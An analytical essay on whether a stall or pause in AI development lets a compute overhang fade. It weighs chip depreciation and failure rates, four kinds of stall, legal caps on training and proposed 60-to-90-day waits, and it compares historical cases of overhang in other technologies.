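5. A stall of three years or more therefore removes most of the overhang.

If this is right, a long pause in AI development poses less risk from a compute overhang than a short one. Each of the four premises is plausible for some kind of stall, but it is hard to find a stall in which all of them are true.

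### Do chips lose most of their value within three years?

The strongest argument for this premise is based on replacement value, the cost of buying the same amount of computing today. If performance per dollar keeps improving by 49% a year, a chip loses 70% of its replacement value in three years, however well its owner maintains it.

Market prices have fallen more slowly. A used H100 had lost 42% of its price by March 2026, and H100 rental prices rose over the year. But those prices depended on a shortage and could easily fall by more than 70% in a slump, so the premise is believable.

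The next step uses "value" in a different sense. Lost value would lead to scrapped chips only if the chips no longer covered their running costs, and a fall in replacement value doesn't show that.

### Do owners scrap chips that have lost their value?

The best reason to scrap a working chip is that a new one could earn more from the same power, as Princeton CITP points out. Newer chips may also wear out sooner. SpaceDaily reports that Luria told AFP that AI processors fail more often than they used to and sometimes run so hot that they burn out.

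But owners who scrap chips to free up power do so to install better ones, which makes the overhang bigger. A B200 does about 2.5 times the work of an H100 for 1.7 times the power, so replacing H100s with B200s at a site that already uses all its available power raises the site's total compute by nearly half.

If the owner doesn't buy new chips, the old ones can keep their power supply and run for as long as they cover their operating costs. After that, the owner can switch them off and store them. Suppose a chip would sell for $60, the price of a used V100 in March 2026, and storing it costs $10 a year. If it has a one-in-ten chance of being worth $2,000 in five years, keeping it is worth $200 on average and costs $110, made up of $50 in storage and the $60 the owner could have sold it for. A bankrupt company may not be able to wait five years, but it can sell the chips to a buyer who will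 store them.

Delta's operators replaced fewer than 1% of their A100s and H100s a year because of burnout. Luria could still be right about Blackwell, because nobody has run those chips long enough to know.

### Would nobody replace them?

Chip purchases could fall a long way. Jeffrey Heninger argues in AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* that AI is one of the main markets for GPUs and the only market for TPUs, so restrictions on AI would reduce demand for chips and slow their improvement. Falling rental prices also make new chips a bad investment well before they make old chips unprofitable to run.

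Even if every chip lasted only three years, purchases could fall by two-thirds without shrinking the compute stock in the long run. The stock would shrink only if the industry stopped buying almost completely.

If a stall stopped companies from installing better chips, the argument that the overhang fades would lose its main support, because old chips become obsolete mainly when competitors install better ones. For the overhang to fade this way, new chips would have to be good enough to make owners throw out their old ones, even though nobody was buying the new ones. A collapse in demand could still make the overhang fade, because rents might then fall below running costs without any competition from new chips.

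### Installed chips and chips a budget could buy

The argument that an overhang fades during a stall also leaves out what developers could buy when the stall ends. An overhang includes both the chips already installed in data centres and the computing power that a given budget could add.

Chips can count as installed overhang even when they are busy. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives an example of how an AI company might report how it uses its chips. In this example, only 7% of the computing power is idle, including spare machines, downtime and new racks that haven't started work. The rest is busy, but the company could switch much of it to a training run.

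Better chips reduce the value of the installed part and enlarge the purchasable part by the same factor. If performance per dollar improves by a fraction *g* each year, then after *t* years:

replacement value of old chips = original cost ÷ (1 + *g*)^*t*

computing power the same budget buys = original amount × (1 + *g*)^*t*

The table applies this to $100 billion of chips after a three-year stall, ignoring failures.

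| Yearly gain in performance per dollar | Replacement value of the old chips | Computing power that $100 billion buys (start = 1) | Old and new chips together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $100 billion | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 10% | $75 billion | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| 30% | $46 billion | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| 49% | $30 billion | 3.3 | 4.3 |
| 115% | $10 billion | 10 | 11 |

Rapid obsolescence is a reason to expect a larger overhang. In the bottom row, chips lose 90% of their value in three years, about as fast as any critic claims, but only because $100 billion now buys ten times as much computing power. A developer that kept its old chips and spent another $100 billion would have eleven times the computing power it started with, compared with only twice as much if chips had not improved at all.

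If the stall slows chip development, as Heninger expects, the result moves towards the top of the table. A given budget then buys less extra computing power, but old chips keep more of their value and stay closer to the best available.

Chips can also lose value because demand for them collapses. If a $40,000 accelerator then sells for $4,000, a developer with cash can buy ten times as many for the same money, as long as enough are for sale. This doesn't add to the world's computing power, but it can give one company a much larger share of it.

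The purchasable part does have one big weakness, which is that it takes time to arrive. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated how long developers have to wait for computing power at different scales:

| What the developer needs | Typical wait |
|---|---|
| Rented chips, up to about $30 million | Almost none |
| Its own chips, up to about $1 billion | Half a year |
| A new data centre | 1 to 2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | 2 to 3 years |
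| A major upgrade to a chip factory | 2 years |
| A new advanced chip factory | 4 to 5 years |

By its estimate, each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year. Some builders are much faster. The AI company xAI finished a data centre for more than 100,000 H100s in 122 days.

A developer with a working site can skip most of the wait for a new one by replacing the chips inside it, so the site's power supply may be more useful for a fast restart than its old chips.

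### Four kinds of stall

What happens to each part of the overhang depends on why the largest training runs stopped growing.

| Stall | Installed chips | What a budget buys at the end | Overhang |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training stops improving, but customers still want inference | Busy, with more arriving | More than before | Grows |
| Demand collapses and sites close | Idle, in storage or with new owners | Cheap used chips, few new ones | Shrinks, and takes longer to use |
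| Law caps training, but factories keep shipping | Busy with other work, with more arriving | More than before | Grows |
| Chip production stops | Busy and scarce | Very little | Shrinks slowly |

### If training stops improving but customers keep buying

Bigger training runs might stop producing better models while people still want to use the existing ones. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, found that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. Some of this growth probably depends on models getting better, but demand could stay high even if it stopped growing. If chip shipments stayed flat, the compute stock would eventually triple even with chips that last only three years, so the overhang would grow.

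The chips would be earning rent, and using them for training would mean giving that up. At autumn 2026 rents, a run the size of Grok 4's would cost about $1 billion in lost rent on H100s, and one ten times as large would cost about $10 billion. A company would pay that only if it expected a much better model, which in this stall would probably require a new training method. Once somebody found one, the hardware to use it would already exist, which is the situation AI Impacts originally called a hardware overhang.

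Fast growth has followed technical stalls before. Heninger found that progress in optical cables had paused because the next design needed three major changes at once. When engineers managed all three, progress caught up with its old trend. Particle accelerators also went through slow periods that ended with new designs. AI Impacts doesn't count either case as an example of overhang, because Heninger wanted to know what happens after a ban, but both are relevant to a stall that begins because researchers have run out of ideas.

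### If demand collapses and sites close

The argument that a compute overhang fades during a stall is strongest if demand collapses. In *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers*, MacCarthy and Klaus (2026) blame a $3 trillion fall in share prices in November 2026 on doubts about AI revenue. They cite an estimate by the research firm Gartner that the industry will spend $7 trillion on infrastructure through 2030 and earn only $3.6 trillion in related revenue. If investors refused to cover the difference, some owners would go bankrupt and close their data centres.

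Owners could store their chips, which would avoid almost all wear. The power supply is harder to keep. When an owner stops paying for a site's electricity, the utility may promise that capacity to another customer. Anybody who wants to use the chips then needs a new site, which takes one to two years to build, or longer if it needs a power plant. If construction starts after a chip has spent three years in storage, the chip might not run again until its fifth year out of use. By then it could have lost its software support, which may end in about 2030 for the H100.

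Staff would also leave. Heninger thinks money might return quickly once a ban ended, though probably without all of the old enthusiasm. People who had changed careers would take longer to bring back, and fewer students would have chosen the field. The same should be true after a crash. A company that reopened a large cluster would have to find engineers who knew how to keep it running, and its own might have left years earlier.

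Even if these losses were large, a lot of computing power could remain, because the stock has grown so quickly. If half of the 50 million or so H100-equivalents expected by the end of 2026 disappeared permanently, the remaining 25 million would match the total in spring 2026. A 90% loss would return the stock to roughly its mid-2024 level. Owners would also tend to close their least efficient sites first, so the share of computing power lost would be smaller than the share of sites closed.

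A crash would therefore make an overhang much slower to use, which could matter a great deal to anyone worried about sudden progress. But only a very deep crash would remove most of the chips.

### If the law caps training but factories keep shipping

Governments could limit AI training without requiring anyone to switch off chips. Dean and Larsen propose that AI companies move computing power from research that makes AI more capable to serving customers and safety research, with independent auditors checking that they do. In their example, the share of computing power for capabilities research falls from 64% to 19%, while the share for customers rises from 19% to 51%.

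If the cap suddenly ended, the company could use 3.4 times as much computing power for capabilities research by moving its chips back, or 6.7 times as much if its total computing power had doubled in the meantime. In the blog version of the proposal, Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, meaning a runaway acceleration of AI research by AI, by about a year. They want governments to use that year to adopt a more durable policy.

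In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the economist Li Gan models a pause agreed by two countries, one of them six months ahead, while computing power keeps growing. If the follower cheated on the first day, it would need 12 months to catch up. After two years, it would need only 5.7 months, because it would have far more chips. The leader therefore has less and less time to discover the cheating and respond. In Gan's main example, each country has good reason to stay in the agreement for about 19 months. After that, the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than cooperation is worth.

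The exact dates depend on invented inputs, including a doubling of computing power every six months, which is a sixteenfold increase in two years. At the 2.5-fold yearly growth that Epoch AI has measured, the same increase would take about three years. The dates are less reliable than the general result, which is that a legal pause gets harder to enforce as long as factories keep shipping chips.

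More computing power after a pause doesn't always mean more danger. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) compares an AI developer that pauses for a year with one that never stops. The developer that paused comes back with four times as many chips and moves through the later stages faster. In the paper's model, some of the danger builds up with every month that a powerful AI system exists, so less time in those stages means less danger.

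In the example, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% by nearly five percentage points, even if safety researchers learn nothing during the pause. A pause that starts after month 13 raises the probability, because the developer spends the pause with a more dangerous model. These results assume that advancing twice as fast to the same level is no more dangerous in total. Gan accepts that if faster progress is disproportionately dangerous, the catch-up could add risk, as people who worry about overhangs fear.

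### If chip production stops

With no new chips to buy, the purchasable part of the overhang would nearly vanish, and the installed part would shrink as chips failed. This is the only one of the four stalls in which the world's computing power must eventually decline, though the decline would be slow at Delta's failure rates. Old chips would also become scarce, so their owners would take good care of them.

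*What if we stopped making GPUs for a bit?*, a short post on the forum LessWrong, considers a 95% cut in GPU production for a few years. Its author guesses that if the leaders of the chip industry agreed to stop, it might gain "a few months or a year". A commenter objects that any company that broke the agreement would benefit enormously.

Neither mentions the existing chips, which make a big difference. If shipments fell to 5% of their current level, they would still add about 2.3 million H100-equivalents a year, or 4.6% of the stock at the end of 2026. If 1% of chips failed each year, the stock would keep growing slowly.

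AI progress could slow much more than the stock of computing power did. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) measures AI ability by the length of the software tasks that AI agents can complete with a 50% success rate. From 2019 to 2025, this length doubled about every seven months. In the paper's model, halving the growth rate of computing power halves the growth rate of task length, so the doubling time would become about 14 months. In one illustrative forecast, a slowdown in computing growth delays AI that can do month-long tasks from 2029 to 2033.

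In this model, task length would stop growing if computing power stopped growing. That conclusion is probably too strong. The largest AI developers don't use most of the world's AI chips, so they could keep adding computing power for a while by buying or renting other companies' chips. The model also assumes there can be no runaway improvement in software alone.

After a halt in production, idle equipment could restart fairly soon, but a destroyed or dismantled factory would take four to five years to replace. A war over Taiwan could therefore keep production from growing sharply until long after the fighting ended, and developers would depend on their old chips throughout.

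### A wait of 60 to 90 days

Most of the pauses AI companies discussed in late 2026 were too short for a chip's lifetime to matter. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejects a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" but wants speed limits on AI that improves itself. He recommended that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build its successors, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

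Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait, which it may lengthen. It also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

The table compares the chips that would fail during each of these periods with the new ones that would arrive if computing power kept growing 2.5-fold a year.

| Wait | Lost if 1% fail each year | Lost if 9% fail each year | Growth from new chips |
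|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 0.04% | 0.3% | 4% |
| Six weeks | 0.1% | 1% | 11% |
| 60 days | 0.2% | 1.5% | 16% |
| 90 days | 0.2% | 2.2% | 25% |

Even at the pessimistic 9% rate, new chips would outnumber the failed ones by more than ten to one. The old chips would lose about 9% of their replacement value in 90 days but would do the same work as before.

The extra computing power wouldn't create much of an overhang either. The largest training runs have been growing about fivefold a year, or nearly 50% every 90 days, so a developer that stopped for 90 days would have about that much growth to catch up on. But under Amodei's proposal, developers could still train models during the wait, as long as the newest model didn't help, so the chips would stay in use.

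### Have other technologies had overhangs?

Heninger looked for technologies where an outside event, such as a war or ban, stopped progress while an important input kept improving. If overhangs are common, some of these technologies should have jumped back to their old trend afterwards. The search covered several hundred graphs, including 135 entries in a database of technology costs and 21 case studies of sudden progress.

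The closest match to an overhang was the land speed record. It hardly improved between 1939 and 1963, while engineers developed jet engines for aircraft. Then someone put a jet engine in a car, and the record rose very quickly for two years, though it didn't quite reach the earlier trend. Heninger notes that few people put much money into breaking the record, so a more important technology might have used jet engines sooner.

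Alcohol in the United States was another candidate, because Prohibition banned it from 1920 to 1933 while other industries became more productive. Heninger couldn't find good price data, but Americans drank less after the ban than before, which doesn't suggest that alcohol had suddenly become cheap. Nuclear power has never recovered from its regulatory slowdown, and even its supporters expect lighter rules only to bring costs back to 1960s levels, not to produce all the progress implied by the old trend.

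The US Navy between the world wars is a disputed example of an overhang. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 restricted new battleships, and the treaty system broke down in 1936. Aircraft improved greatly in the meantime. The United States had seven large aircraft carriers when it entered the Second World War and added 27 more by 1945. Those who see an overhang here argue that carriers had become the most important warships and that Japan hadn't planned for so many.

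Heninger looked into the case and rejected it. The figures for the size of the fleet mixed warships with support ships and were sometimes wrong by a factor of ten. The size of a navy also depends mostly on how threatened a country feels. The United States would have built many carriers in a war with Japan whether or not there had been a treaty, though probably not as many if it had started with more. The example shows that a rich country can expand very quickly when it has a reason to, but it is poor evidence that the earlier limits caused the expansion.

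Heninger concludes that overhangs are uncommon and that AI progress would more likely resume at its old speed or a slower one. Heninger's search for past examples is a good reason not to treat a full catch-up as the default. But few technologies have been completely banned and later had the ban fully lifted, so the lack of examples isn't strong evidence.

Heninger also allows that an input can keep improving, as jet engines did, if the paused technology is only a small part of its market. When Heninger wrote, around the end of 2023, it was reasonable to doubt that this applied to AI chips. By late 2026, inference had become a huge market for them. A ban on only the largest training runs would leave that market in place, so AI chips now look more like jet engines than they did then.

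### How much of an overhang could developers use at once?

Zach Stein-Perlman's *Cruxes for overhang* (2023), also published by AI Impacts, tries to identify the questions the disagreement depends on. One is whether a developer that stops making bigger training runs can later catch up with where it would have been, or can only resume at its old rate. Stein-Perlman expects something in between. A run of 10²⁸ operations, about twenty times the size of Grok 4's, would go better if the developer had done one of 10²⁷ the year before. A developer that paused would also miss out on the revenue, investment and talented staff that AI progress brings in, and on better AI tools that speed up research.

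How the restriction ends also matters. A cap that expires on a known date, or that a court strikes down, could release the whole overhang at once, while one that rises gradually would release it in steps. Stein-Perlman therefore advises governments to decide in advance what will follow a cap, and prefers a rising limit or safety audits to a fixed cap that simply ends.

Some opponents of the overhang argument point out that a pause would reduce investment in factories, data centres and research as well as training, and that many of the delayed steps have to happen in order. Developers might then need almost as long to use up an overhang as they would have taken to make the same progress without a pause. In that case, the pause would have gained time and lost very little. The usual reply is that a realistic pause would cover only the largest training runs, while chips and methods kept improving.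 The opponents' case is strong if the stall is a crash but weak if it is a narrow legal cap.

In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) also worries about pauses. He thinks stopping AI progress and resuming it later from a worse position would be a blunder, and he prefers adjusting the speed of development.

Some people also use the overhang argument to justify building AI faster, because if the best AI systems always needed most of the world's computing power, nobody could suddenly run thousands of them. *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?*, from the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls this a bad argument. It argues that AI may become dangerous quite suddenly at some level of ability, and that an AI that needs a large share of the world's computers might soon design a far more efficient successor.

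The supplement also points out that training can take much more hardware than running the finished model, so every large run frees up chips that could then run many copies. This kind of overhang can occur without a pause, and most of the chips would be nearly new. The supplement adds that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, used the overhang argument in 2023 to justify moving quickly and then rushed to build far more computing hardware. This casts doubt on Altman's reasons, but it doesn't show whether the argument is right.

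None of these works discusses how long chips last. Heninger comes closest by asking whether chips would keep improving. Gan's 2026 models are more precise about computing power, but they assume it grows at a fixed rate and don't separately account for failed or retired chips. Rice's 2026 model includes short-lived AI hardware, but it covers the economy rather than pauses.

Adding chip failures to Gan's case would change little. If 9% of chips failed each year and the growth rate didn't already account for this, computing power would grow 13-fold during a two-year pause instead of 16-fold. Research speed in the model depends on the square root of computing power, so it would rise 3.6-fold instead of fourfold. Retiring every chip at three years would matter even less, because chips that old would make up under 2% of a stock that quadruples each year.

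Stopping new shipments would make a much bigger difference. If computing power stayed constant, the follower in Gan's model would need as long to catch up two years into the pause as on its first day.
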